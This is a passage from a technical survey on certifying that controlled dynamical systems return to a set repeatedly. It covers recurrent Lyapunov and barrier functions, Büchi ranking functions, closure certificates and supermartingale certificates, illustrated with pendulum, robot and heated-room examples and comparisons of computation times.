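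Siegelmann and colleagues call such a V a recurrent Lyapunov function. In the version that proves exponential convergence, every state x other than the equilibrium needs some time s between 0 and τ for which

e^(αs) V(φ(s, x)) ≤ V(x),

where φ(s, x) is the state that the closed loop reaches from x after time s. The system must also be inside the region under study at that time. For the pendulum, s = 0.5 works with any α up to 0.78 per second.

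They also prove that, conversely, if the system converges exponentially at rate λ, any ordinary measure of distance from the equilibrium satisfies this condition for every α < λ, provided τ is long enough. An engineer can therefore simulate longer runs instead of searching for a special function.

One simulated run can cover a whole neighbourhood of starting states. Let ‖x‖ be the distance from the equilibrium, and suppose that runs starting within r of each other are at most re^(Lt) apart after time t. If the run from x satisfies

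e^(αt)(‖φ(t, x)‖ + re^(Lt)) ≤ ‖x‖ − r

at some t up to τ, then every start within r of x passes the test. (If the region is not a ball in the chosen measure of distance, a second check ensures that these runs are inside it at time t.) If the test fails, the algorithm divides the neighbourhood into smaller cells and tries again. The cells do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can check many of them at once.

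For the pendulum, with V as the measure of distance, L is 4 per second. With α = 0, a half-second run from the corner covers all starts within 0.038 of it, while a one-second run covers only those within 0.015. V has fallen much further by then, but the bound on how far neighbouring runs can separate has grown even faster.

Cells can be larger further from the equilibrium, where a given error matters less. The number of runs therefore grows only with log(R/ε), where R is the radius of the region and ε is the radius of a small ball around the equilibrium that the check leaves out. A uniform grid would need on the order of (R/ε)^d runs for d state variables. The theoretical bound on the number of runs still grows steeply with d, because it contains a factor of at least 9^d.

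Siegelmann and colleagues compared their method with sum-of-squares programming on systems with random quadratic terms. A larger certified decay rate is better.

| State variables | Strength of quadratic terms | Certified rate, simulated runs | Certified rate, sum of squares | Time, simulated runs | Time, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 0.97 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.06 s |
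| 2 | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

The simulated runs gave better rates in all six cases, but they took less time only for the systems with three variables. The proof assumes each simulated run is exact, so a strict guarantee would also need a margin for numerical error.

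The theorems concern equilibria, but one of the test systems shows how they can apply to a repeating motion. Siegelmann and colleagues describe a group of coupled oscillators that synchronise by the differences between their angles, which are all zero at synchrony. If every oscillator also turned at the same constant speed, these differences would obey the same equations, and the certificate would then prove convergence to a shared rotation. Removing the timing turns the cycle into an equilibrium, as transverse coordinates do for walking robots.

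Shen and colleagues earlier used returns to estimate regions of attraction without any model of the system. Their algorithm starts with a large ball, simulates runs from random points in it, and shrinks the ball whenever a run fails to return within k steps. On a system with two state variables, it needed 7,024 samples and found 14 failures. A union of 50 balls approximated the region better, but needed 17,481 samples and produced 191 failures.

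These tests stopped once the estimate excluded every point already known to lie outside the true region, but those points would not be known for an unfamiliar system. The method converges to a correct region with probability 1 under its assumptions, but a long series of successful samples does not prove that it has converged.

### What happens between visits

A run can return to a set on time and still violate a constraint while outside it. For example, the frictionless rotating pendulum might have a speed limit of 9.2 radians per second, and S might contain the states within 0.1 radians of the top on runs that cross it in the positive direction at between 2 and 3 radians per second. All states in S are well below the limit, and every run from S returns to it within 1.29 seconds. But a run that crosses the top at 3 radians per second passes the bottom at 9.35, so it breaks the limit on every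 turn.

The earlier bound on how far a run can travel between visits is too loose to help here. With distances in radians and radians per second, L is 10.3 per second, and the bound allows an excursion of about 200,000 units.

A direct check of the excursion works much better. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that the re-entry argument also works in continuous time for any fixed policy. They show that if a set is closed, bounded and τ-recurrent, the states the system visits within time τ of starting in it form an invariant set. For the pendulum, if the speed at the top is kept between 2 and 2.4, the speed at the bottom stays below 9.18, which is within the limit.

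If the policy is not fixed, the proof also has to specify which controls it allows. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, describe recurrent control barrier functions for this case. An ordinary barrier function restricts how fast h may fall at every moment. The recurrent version requires that, for every state x in the region, some control satisfies

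e^(γt) h(φ(t, x, u)) ≥ h(x)

at some time t up to τ when the system is in the region. Here φ(t, x, u) is the state after time t under the control signal u, and γ > 0 may depend on the value of h on arrival. A simple choice for h is the distance to the edge of a set, counted as negative outside it. The set where h ≥ 0 is then controlled τ-recurrent.

For safety, Liu and Mallada also require this set not to overlap the "backward τ-reachable tube" of the unsafe states. They do not say whether this tube contains the states from which every control leads to an unsafe state within τ, or those from which at least one control does. The distinction matters for a train on a circular track, for example.

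The track is 4 metres long, with a station at 0 metres and a broken rail at 3 metres. The train cannot stop or reverse, but it can choose any speed between 1 and 4 m/s. τ is one second.

- At 4 m/s, the train is back at the station after one second, so the station is controlled τ-recurrent. On the way, it crosses the broken rail after 0.75 seconds.
- At 1 m/s, the train does not reach the broken rail for three seconds. The station is therefore not in the tube if the tube requires every control to lead to danger within one second.

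With the "every control" definition, the station passes both tests, yet the train crosses the broken rail on every lap at any speed. The proof fails because one control returns the train on time and a different one avoids danger for one second. With the "some control" definition, the station is in the tube because the train can reach the broken rail in 0.75 seconds, so the station correctly fails the safety test.

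The "some control" definition is sound but strict. If a robot can drive at 1 m/s in any direction and τ is five seconds, its recurrent set must stay five metres away from every obstacle, even if the robot would never drive toward one. A less strict condition also suffices. Every state in the set must have a control that both returns the system to the set within τ and avoids danger on the way. By the re-entry argument, the system can then stay safe forever.

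Simulated runs suit this condition because each run can be checked both for avoiding danger and for returning to the set. For a run to cover all starts within r of its own, it must stay more than re^(Lt) away from danger until it returns, and it must end at least that far inside the set. Simulating a sample of controls cannot show that every control avoids danger.

The recurrence filter of van Wijk and colleagues constrains only where the drone would end up under the backup policy, so the drone could hit a gate and still satisfy the guarantee if the simulation let it keep flying. To prevent collisions as well, a filter must restrict the drone's flight under both the main policy and the backup.

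Liu and Mallada prove safety between visits in a different way. They design a barrier for a simple model in which the controller sets the robot's velocity directly, and a second controller then makes the real robot follow that velocity. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and suppose the barrier lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh. If the velocity error is at most Me^(−βt) times its initial size e₀, with β > α, the robot never hits an obstacle as long as it starts with

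h ≥ Me₀/(β − α).

They use a recurrence condition to establish the bound on the velocity error. The bound holds at all times, including between returns.

The test used a point robot that had to pass two round obstacles, with β = 2.45 and M = 3.24. With α = 0.5, the robot stayed clear of both. With α = 1, it started too close to an obstacle for its initial velocity error and entered the unsafe region. It also entered the unsafe region with α = 5, where β is smaller than α and the theorem does not apply.

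The successful run gives only limited support to the theorem. Liu and Mallada derive these values of β and M for the case where the barrier leaves the desired velocity unchanged. Near an obstacle, the barrier changes that velocity, and they treat the change as a disturbance. Their theory then guarantees only that the robot stays within an enlarged set, which can include states slightly inside an obstacle.

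## Certificates that a set is visited infinitely often

Checking every excursion for a timely return means computing the excursion, and it cannot cover tasks whose returns have no time limit. A certificate avoids both problems. It is a function of the state that satisfies a few inequalities, each about a single step of the closed loop, which together imply a property of every infinite run. The inequalities below apply to systems without randomness. (With random disturbances the function only has to fall on average, which makes it a supermartingale.)

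### Why a barrier certificate does not prove progress

The standard certificate for safety is the barrier certificate, such as the polynomial that Zhu and colleagues used to shield their pendulum. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) uses a slightly weaker definition. The function B must still be positive at every unsafe state and at most zero at every starting state, but it may rise from a state x to the next state x′ as long as B(x) ≤ 0 implies B(x′) ≤ 0.

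For the frictionless pendulum with a speed limit of 12 radians per second, B = E − 52.38 is a barrier certificate, where 52.38 is the upper edge of the earlier energy band. But B also certifies a pendulum that hangs at rest. A system that never moves has x′ = x, so it satisfies the condition on the next state for any B. A barrier certificate therefore cannot show that a system ever leaves its initial state.

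### A quantity that has to run out

To prove progress, the function must fall until the system reaches its target. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties*, introduced Büchi ranking functions for this purpose, originally for computer programs. Let G be the target set and δ a fixed positive number. A function V is a Büchi ranking function if

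- V(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ 0 implies V(x′) ≥ 0, and
- V(x) ≥ 0 implies V(x′) ≤ V(x) − δ whenever x is outside G.

Inside G, V may rise by any amount. If disturbances allow several next states, the conditions must hold for all of them.

Suppose a run visited G only finitely often. It would then stay outside G from some step on. If V equals V₀ at that step, then after k more steps V is at most V₀ − kδ. This is negative for k > V₀/δ, which contradicts the second condition. So every run visits G infinitely often.

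If V never exceeds M, the argument also limits a run to M/δ consecutive steps outside G, so G is recurrent with a time limit of M/δ + 1 steps. If V has no upper bound, the run still visits G infinitely often, but the gaps between visits may grow.

When each state has only one possible next state, a ranking function exists whenever the property holds, because V can be the number of steps until the next visit. A ranking function can also succeed where an algorithm that works backward from the goal never finishes. In the earlier game with arbitrary waits for parcels, for example, the number of steps left to wait is a ranking function because it falls by one per step and increases only at a visit.

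### The rotating pendulum

Let the pendulum rotate in the positive direction at between 2 and 12 radians per second, and record its state every 0.05 seconds. It then advances by 0.1 to 0.6 radians per step. Measure θ from 0 at the top to 2π at the next crossing, and let the target be the first 0.6 radians past the top, so that no step can jump over it. Set V = 0 in the target and

V = (2π − θ) + 0.1

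everywhere else. Apart from the added 0.1, this is the angle left to the top.

A step that stays outside the target reduces V by at least 0.1. A step across the top also does, because it takes V from above 0.1 to 0. V is therefore a ranking function on these states with δ = 0.1, and the pendulum returns to the target infinitely often. Outside the target, V is at most 2π − 0.6 + 0.1 = 5.78, so the pendulum can spend at most 57 consecutive steps outside. Successive visits are therefore at most 58 steps, or 2.9 seconds, apart.

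The proof uses only the two speed limits, so it holds for any policy that keeps the speed between them, with or without friction. But the bound is loose because it treats the pendulum as moving at 2 radians per second all the way round. For the frictionless pendulum, V can instead be based on the time that a run crossing the top at 2 radians per second would take to return there, which lowers the bound to 1.1 seconds.

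The proof fails if the speed can approach zero. A pendulum with exactly the energy it would have at rest at the top, E = g/ℓ, climbs toward the top but never arrives. Near the top, its remaining angle shrinks by about a fifth per step, from 0.1 radians to 0.080, then 0.064. The pendulum never reaches the target even though V decreases at every step, because the decreases shrink toward zero and no fixed positive δ is smaller than all of them.

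If we exclude that energy but allow all higher ones, the angle still fails as a ranking function, even though every run returns infinitely often. The time a run has left before it reaches the top works, since it falls by 0.05 seconds per step, but it has no upper bound over the whole set.

### An automaton that runs alongside the system

The patrol robot needed an extra variable to record which room comes next. A Büchi automaton can keep this kind of record for any task in linear temporal logic. It has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and reads a label at each step, such as the robot's current room. Verifiers pair the system's state x with the automaton's state q and treat (x, q) as the state of one larger system, called the product.

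Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with room A at 0 metres and room B at 10 metres, moving one metre per step. The automaton has the states "A next" and "B next", and switches when the robot reaches the room it is waiting for. Let the target be the moment when the robot is in B while B is next. The ranking function is the distance left in the round:

- V = x + 10 if A is next,
- V = 10 − x if B is next.

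The function falls by 1 at every step outside the target B. After a visit to B it jumps from 0 to 19, so visits are at most 20 steps apart, the exact length of a round. A function of the position alone could not work, because the robot passes every point of the corridor in both directions.

Software can translate any linear temporal logic formula into a Büchi automaton, but the automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same label. Some of its runs may then fail to accept even though the robot satisfies the formula. For formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, Chatterjee and colleagues recommend proving directly that the product visits its accepting states infinitely often. That recommendation doesn't cover "eventually always a", written F G a, which has no deterministic Büchi automaton.

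For such formulas, the verifier instead builds an automaton for the negation, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the task. It must then prove that no run of the product visits the accepting states infinitely often. Negating a formula adds only one symbol, but the number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

A barrier certificate can sometimes do this by proving that the product never reaches an accepting state. But that condition is stricter than necessary, since a run may visit these states a few times and still satisfy the task. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) attributes this limitation to barrier certificates involving only a state and its immediate successor.

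### Functions of pairs of states

Closure certificates, which Murali and colleagues introduced in 2024, describe what can follow what over any number of steps. A closure certificate T takes two states and satisfies

- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 for every state x and its next state x′, and
- T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever T(x′, y) ≥ 0.

By induction, T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever y comes later than x on some run. T(x, y) may also be non-negative when no run leads from x to y, so T over-approximates the real behaviour. The safety proof requires T(x, y) to be negative by a fixed margin whenever x is a starting state and y is an unsafe state.

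To prove that runs visit a set D only finitely often, T must be bounded and meet one more condition. For every starting state x₀ and all y and z in D,

if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ,

where ξ is a fixed positive number. Each later visit to D then lowers T(x₀, ·) by at least ξ, while the first two conditions keep it at or above zero. So the visits must stop. Applied to the automaton for the negated formula, with its accepting states as D, this proves the original formula.

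A certificate defined on pairs of states can be a simpler function than one defined on single states. In one example by Murali and colleagues, a system starts at 1, 3 or 5 and always jumps to 0, while 2 and 4 are unsafe. A barrier certificate has to change sign between each pair of neighbouring numbers from 1 to 5, which no quadratic polynomial can do. The linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate, because only 0 can follow any state.

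Their comparison on an oscillator model is less convincing. They found the linear closure certificate T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y in about ten minutes and reported that the linear program for a linear barrier certificate had no solution. But B(x) = x − 2.44 satisfies all three barrier conditions as they define them. The starting phases are below 1.75, the unsafe ones begin at 2.443, and any phase from 0 to 2.44 moves to one between 0.96 and 2.17. The search probably failed because a linear program cannot express "if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0" and has to use a stronger inequality. A certificate of a given form can therefore exist even when the search for it fails.

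In another case study, two heated rooms start at between 21 and 24 degrees, and the task is that at least one room is at 26 degrees or below only finitely often. Finding the certificate took about an hour and a half. Under the model's equations, even rooms that start at 21 degrees pass 26 degrees after 11 steps and settle near 29.6, so the example tests the method on an easy question.

Closure certificates take more computation than barrier certificates because they have twice as many variables. For a cart-pole with four state variables and polynomials of degree 6, the main matrix in a sum-of-squares search has 35 rows for a barrier certificate and 165 for a closure certificate, which gives the closure certificate's matrix about 22 times as many entries. Temporal-logic tasks multiply the computation again by the square of the number of automaton states.

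### Adding a controller

In *Control Closure Certificates*, Murali, Oumer and Zamani (2025) search for a controller and its certificate together. From every state x, at least one control must lead to a next state x′ with T(x, x′) ≥ 0, and the controller chooses such a control. Their method covers tasks that require infinitely many visits to one set, only finitely many to another, or both.

They also show the limits of a simple certificate for infinitely many visits. If T is bounded and T(x₀, ·) must change by at least ξ in the same direction at each step outside the target, then no gap between visits can be longer than the range of T divided by ξ. The patrol robot that doubles its waiting time visits both rooms infinitely often, but it has no certificate of this form because the gaps between its visits grow without bound.

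One remedy is a ranking function that is bounded only from below. Another is to count the visits and use a different ranking function after each one, up to a chosen maximum. The final function then has to cover all later visits, and the controller has to keep the count in memory.

The case study is an oscillator with two state variables that also describes wind-driven swinging of an overhead power line. The system starts outside its permitted bounds, and the controller has to make it visit the region inside them infinitely often and part of the region outside them only finitely often. Murali and colleagues found certificates of degree 3, but searches above degree 4 ran out of memory.

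This task does not require oscillation. With the control at −3, the oscillation dies out and the line comes to rest inside the bounds, which satisfies both requirements. With the control at 0.5, the line keeps moving around a loop that also lies inside the bounds.

### Several simpler functions instead of one

Two papers from 2026 replace one complicated closure certificate with several simpler functions. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) uses a sequence of functions T₀, T₁, …, T_k. T₀ covers pairs of states one step apart, T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, and so on. The last function covers all longer separations, and it is the only one that has to decrease between visits. This is enough because a run with infinitely many visits also has infinitely many that are more than k steps apart.

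For a predator–prey model with three variables, a 492-second search up to degree 5 found no single certificate. Three functions of degree 4, found in 133 seconds, proved that the populations enter a certain region only finitely often. In a model of two cooled rooms, the task was to stay in one region until the system enters another and remains there. A 52-second search up to degree 6 found no single certificate for this task, but finding three functions of degree 3 took 33 seconds.

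*Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) instead lets the condition on each function depend on the others. Each function's value at (x, y) must be at least a weighted sum of all the functions' values at (x′, y), with non-negative weights. So if all the values at (x′, y) are non-negative, those at (x, y) are too.

Different functions may also decrease between different visits. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose a run visited D infinitely often, and label each pair of visits with a function that decreases from the earlier visit to the later one. The theorem gives an infinite subset of the visits in which every pair has the same label. That function would have to decrease forever while remaining non-negative, which is impossible.

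This freedom depends on comparing every pair of visits, however far apart they are. If only consecutive visits were compared, one function could fall on each trip from one region to another and rise on each trip back, while a second function did the reverse. One of the two would fall on every trip, yet the system could alternate between the regions forever.

The same paper gives an alternative that needs less computation because it uses functions of single states. These functions may not increase anywhere and must all decrease by a fixed amount at each visit to D, so again only finitely many visits are possible. The table compares the methods, using barrier certificates as the single-state method for the two safety tasks.

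| System and task | Functions of one state | One function of pairs | Several functions of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turn rotation, safety | Degree 5, 25 s | Degree 5, 48 s | Degree 3, 19 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, safety | Degree 5, 69 s | Degree 5, 1,263 s | Degree 4, 119 s |
| Three coupled oscillators, finite visits | Degree 3, 50 s | None found up to degree 4 | Degree 3, 391 s |
| Predator–prey model with four variables, temporal logic | Degree 5, 210 s | None found up to degree 4 | Degree 3, 3,003 s |

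Several functions of pairs worked in all four cases, but functions of single states were faster in three. The weights had to be chosen by experiment before each search, and Oumer and colleagues list avoiding this as future work. For the coupled oscillators, they replaced each sine with a cubic polynomial, so the proof applies to that approximation.

The quarter-turn rotation is the only one of these systems that repeats, and it has a much easier safety proof. Each step maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, −x₁), so every run returns to its start after four steps. If the small starting box misses the unsafe regions in all four of its positions, the system is safe forever by the re-entry argument. Certificates are more useful when no such short cycle is known.

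No case study in these four papers on closure certificates involves a neural policy. Only the 2025 control study requires infinitely many visits, and a system at rest can satisfy that requirement.

### Training a certificate and then checking it

A neural network can replace the polynomial. For a ranking function, the training algorithm samples states and penalises each violation, for example with the loss

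max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + δ)

at every sampled state outside the target. A neural closure certificate takes two states as its input and learns from sampled pairs in the same way. If the policy is also a network, x′ depends on it, so a proof has to cover both networks together.

Zero loss shows only that the inequalities hold at the samples. Suppose a robot drives around a 10-metre track in steps of 0.1 metres, but its policy outputs zero speed on a stretch one millimetre long. The distance left in the lap looks like a good ranking function. A thousand random samples have about a 90 percent chance of missing the faulty stretch, in which case the loss is zero. Yet from one start in a hundred, the robot lands on the stretch during its first lap and stops there forever.

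The usual remedy is to alternate training with a check. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, describes a loop in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which the learner adds to its training data. At that time, exact verifiers could handle only small networks, with fewer than 200 neurons for one common method and up to 30 for another. Murali and colleagues used the same loop to fit their 2024 polynomials to between 50 and 400 sampled points. They note that in general the loop may never end.

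A fine enough grid of samples can also give a proof. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* requires every inequality to hold with a margin at the sampled points. If every state is within ε of a sample, and the difference between the two sides of an inequality changes at a rate of at most L, a margin of at least Lε guarantees that the inequality holds everywhere.

Suppose the speed on the track falls from normal to zero over half a millimetre on each side of the faulty stretch. The step length then changes by up to 200 metres per metre of track. If V must fall by at least 0.05 metres per step, samples taken at normal speed have a margin of 0.05 metres, so ε can be at most 0.25 millimetres. This requires 20,000 evenly spaced samples, some of which land on the faulty stretch and show that the ranking function is invalid.

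For a closure certificate, the grid has to cover pairs of states. Two state variables with 100 values each give 10,000 sampled states and 100 million pairs, and the condition for finite visits involves triples of states. Oumer and colleagues describe this sampling method but use sum-of-squares programming in both case studies, so they do not show how well sampling works in practice.

Without such a check, samples can still support a statistical claim. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains neural certificates on recorded runs and bounds the probability that a certificate fails on a new run. It covers safety, reaching a goal, and reaching a goal while avoiding danger, but not visiting a set infinitely often. For the faulty track, a bound of 2 percent per run could be correct even though one robot in a hundred stops forever on its first lap.

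## Random disturbances and the risk per cycle

Wind, uneven ground and sensor noise can give even a good policy a small chance of failing on each cycle, and these chances accumulate on a task that never ends.

Suppose each cycle fails with probability at least p > 0, whatever happened before. The chance of surviving n cycles is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the probability of never failing is zero, however small p is. If cycles fail independently with probability p = 0.0001 each, the system has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 cycles. The mean time to failure is 1/p, or 10,000 cycles, which is less than three hours for a walking robot if each cycle is one step and takes one second. To survive a million cycles with 99 percent probability, p can be at most about one in 100 million.

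Failure is not certain if the risk per cycle shrinks fast enough. If cycle n fails with probability 1/(n + 1)², the system has a 1/2 chance of never failing, because the risks have a finite sum. If the probability is instead 1/(n + 1), the sum is infinite, and the chance of surviving the first n cycles is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero.

A system can be certain to fail even without a minimum risk on every cycle. It fails with probability 1 if its chance of *eventually* failing is at least some fixed c > 0 from every working state. This follows from Orey's theorem, a standard result that Abate, Giacobbe, Ichtchenko and Roy (2026) recall in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*.

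For such systems, a verifier can still prove an upper limit on the risk per cycle. If every starting state of a cycle leads to a safe return with probability at least 1 − p, then by the re-entry argument the system survives n cycles with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. The mean time to failure is at least 1/p cycles. The limit has to hold for the worst starting state, because an average over starting states can hide a few bad ones that the system visits often. Testing is a slow way to establish such a limit. Even if the cycles are independent, showing with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 cycles without a failure.

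### Disturbances with and without a limit

The rimless wheel shows how much depends on the type of noise. On a slope of 0.08 radians, its squared speed after each landing had to stay above 0.95. Now suppose uneven ground adds a random amount w_n at each landing:

ω²_{n+1} = 0.5(ω_n² + 1.20) + w_n.

If w_n is always between −0.12 and 0.12, the wheel never stops. Even from a squared speed of 0.95, the next value is at least 1.075 − 0.12 = 0.955, so the safe speeds still form an invariant set.

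If w_n instead follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, it is unbounded, and the wheel eventually stops with probability 1. The squared speed varies around 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.058, so the threshold is about 4.3 standard deviations away. The wheel takes roughly 120,000 steps on average to stop, or about a day and a half. Doubling the standard deviation of w_n cuts this to about 80 steps.

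A system that is certain to fail eventually can also take so long to fail that it does not matter. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) uses the system x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, with w_t drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Once x is between −0.2 and 0.9, it never leaves that range. With normally distributed noise of the same variance, x would eventually leave even the wider range from −1 to 1, but only after about 10⁵⁰ steps on average. An engineer therefore needs the mean time to failure as well as the probability of never failing.

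### What a supermartingale proves

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. It may still rise on a particular step.

To bound the chance of ever leaving a safe set X, a verifier looks for a function V ≥ 0 such that

- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) for every x in X, where x′ is the random next state, and
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every x outside X.

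The chance of ever leaving X is then at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. If each run stops when it leaves X, the expected value of V never rises above V(x₀), and every run that leaves ends with a value of at least 1. If more than a fraction V(x₀) of the runs left, the average would therefore be higher than V(x₀), which is impossible.

For example, suppose a robot drives k metres from the edge of a platform. Each step takes it one metre further away with probability 0.55 and one metre closer with probability 0.45. The function V(k) = (9/11)ᵏ equals 1 at the edge, and its expected value stays the same after each step. A robot that starts 20 metres away therefore has at most a 1.8 percent chance of ever falling off. It has a positive probability of staying safe forever because it tends to move away from the edge.

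If there is a wall 20 metres from the edge, the robot stays where it is when it tries to go further. V then rises on average at the wall, so the proof fails. In fact, the robot now falls off with probability 1, after about 2,800 steps on average. Machines that repeat a cycle resemble the robot with the wall because they keep returning to the same states and so cannot drift away from danger.

A weaker condition still bounds the risk for a limited time. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the chance of failure within T steps is at most V(x₀) + cT, because V(x_t) + c(T − t) is a supermartingale. For example, if the risk is 0.0001 per cycle, V can be zero until the system fails, and c is 0.0001. The bound is then 1 percent for 100 cycles, almost exactly the true figure. For 10,000 cycles it is 100 percent, while the true figure is 63 percent.

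### Returning infinitely often with probability one

Supermartingales can also prove repeated visits. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy start from a Streett pair (A, B), a condition that a run satisfies if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. If A contains all states, this is the Büchi condition for B. Their certificate, the Streett supermartingale, is a function V ≥ 0 on an invariant set with fixed numbers ε > 0 and M > 0 such that, on average, V

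- falls by at least ε at each step from a state in A but not in B,
- rises by at most M at each step from a state in B, and
- does not rise anywhere else.

Every run then satisfies the pair with probability 1. For the Büchi condition, V works like the ranking functions for systems without randomness, except that it only has to decrease on average. A run takes at most V/ε steps on average to reach B, where V is evaluated at the run's starting state.

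Suppose the robot that patrols a 10-metre corridor moves one metre per step but slips and stays in place 10 percent of the time. The distance left in its round then falls by 0.9 metres per step on average, so the robot completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1. A round takes 22.2 steps on average, compared with 20 without slips. But no time limit T holds for every round, because the robot will eventually slip any given number of times in a row.

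Proving the two parts of the pair together is more useful than proving them separately when neither part is certain. In one of the 2024 examples, a process starts at 0 and then counts through either the positive numbers or the negative odd numbers, each with probability one half. The task is to visit even numbers infinitely often or eventually stay negative. Each part has probability one half, but at least one is certain to hold. The function V that equals 1 at odd numbers and 0 at even numbers proves this.

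For a task written in temporal logic, the software pairs the system with a deterministic Streett automaton. It then assumes a simple form for the certificate, the invariant set and, where needed, the controller, and uses the solver Z3 to find the coefficients. Abate and colleagues solved eleven problems this way, each in under 30 seconds. The systems were random walks, a heated room and similar models with a single numerical variable.

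For the heated room, the software took 4.11 seconds to find a controller that eventually keeps the temperature between 292 and 298 kelvin. A permanent guarantee is possible here too because the random fluctuation is at most 0.1 kelvin per step. Under the model's equation, the temperature eventually stays between about 292.1 and 297.0 kelvin.

Another problem looks like a patrol between two regions. Its formula requires x to be at or above 100 infinitely often if it is at or below 0 infinitely often. The software found a controller with one bit of memory that raises x in jumps of 56 and then lets it fall by 1 per step. Apart from noise, x soon stays above 100 for good. This satisfies the formula without going back and forth, because the formula does not require visits to the lower region.

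A known safe set makes the search faster. In a harder version of the room task, finding a controller, certificate and invariant set together took 28.58 seconds. When a shield already kept the temperature below 310 kelvin and the invariant set was supplied, the search took 4.64 seconds.

### Returning infinitely often with a stated probability

A Streett supermartingale cannot be used if there is a small chance of permanent failure. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines two functions. One gives an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves a certain set. The other proves that, with probability 1, the system either leaves that set or visits the target infinitely often. Together they give a lower bound on the probability that the system visits the target infinitely often.

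They call the combination a limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale, after the automaton that represents the task. Such an automaton may have a choice of transitions at first, but after a certain point no choice remains. The certificate includes the rule for making the earlier choices.

The safety function V_safe starts at or below a number η < 0 and must be at least 0 at states from which the automaton can no longer accept. While V_safe is not positive, it has to fall by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes in one step must lie in a range of width M. The probability of success is then at least

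1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

In the running example, x changes at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, but gets stuck if it exceeds 100. It starts between 2 and 3 and has to visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often. With V_safe = −9 + (5/16)x, η is −8, ε is 5/32 and M is 1, so the chance of failure is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 percent. The bound is conservative because V_safe reaches zero at x = 28.8, far below 100.

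Henzinger and colleagues solved six verification and five control problems on random walks of this kind. They used linear functions and obtained a probability of 0.9999 for every problem, taking between 0.35 and 172 seconds on each. Verifying infinitely many visits to x ≤ 0 took 27.28 seconds, and finding a controller for the same property on a similar walk took 4.90 seconds.

These walks do not cycle. In the running example, x falls by half a unit per step on average, so it usually drifts toward minus infinity and stays in the target. The safety function depends on such a drift. If V_safe could never go below some number −K, it could not keep falling by ε, and the system would leave the set within K/ε steps on average.

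A gait or a rotating pendulum stays within a bounded region, where a polynomial V_safe has a lower bound. This certificate therefore cannot give a positive probability of cycling forever, even when an invariant set makes the system perfectly safe. Adding a step counter to the state solves this, because V_safe can then decrease as the count grows.

### Certificates that always exist

Henzinger and colleagues note that their certificate may not exist even when the property holds. The same is true of a Streett supermartingale, because it requires a finite average wait, and some systems return with probability 1 although their average wait is infinite. For example, a robot that starts one metre from its target and repeatedly moves one metre forward or back, with equal probability, reaches the target with probability 1. But the average number of steps it takes is infinite, and in about 0.8 percent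 of runs it has not arrived after 10,000 steps.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues illustrate the problem with a casino that lends money. A gambler bets one dollar per flip, on a fair coin while solvent and on a coin biased against the gambler while in debt. Reaching debt takes infinitely long on average, but the gambler still ends up in debt forever with probability 1, which no earlier certificate of this type could prove.

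Their method splits the proof of infinitely many visits to a target B into two parts. The verifier needs a set I such that, from every state in I, the system reaches B or leaves I with probability 1. The probability of infinitely many visits is then at least the probability of never leaving I, which an ordinary supermartingale can bound.

If the task instead requires a set A to be visited only finitely often, the proof adds an absorbing region, from which the chance of returning to A is below 1 by a fixed margin. In the casino example, the gambler is in this region when in debt. A run that enters the region infinitely often would have to escape it infinitely often to keep visiting A, which has probability zero.

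One of their rules for proving that the system reaches the required region allows a function W that stays level on average instead of falling. When W has value r, it must fall by at least d(r) > 0 with probability at least p(r) > 0, and neither p nor d may increase with r. For the solvent gambler, W can be the number of dollars above debt, which falls by 1 with probability 1/2.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that these rules are complete for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. If such a system has a property with probability 1, a certificate exists. If the probability is smaller, there are certificates that come arbitrarily close to it. The way of splitting the proof also works for continuous states, such as the angle of a pendulum, but the completeness result for the two concrete rules does not. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues worked out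 the casino certificates by hand and left automatic search as an open problem.

### Value functions as certificates

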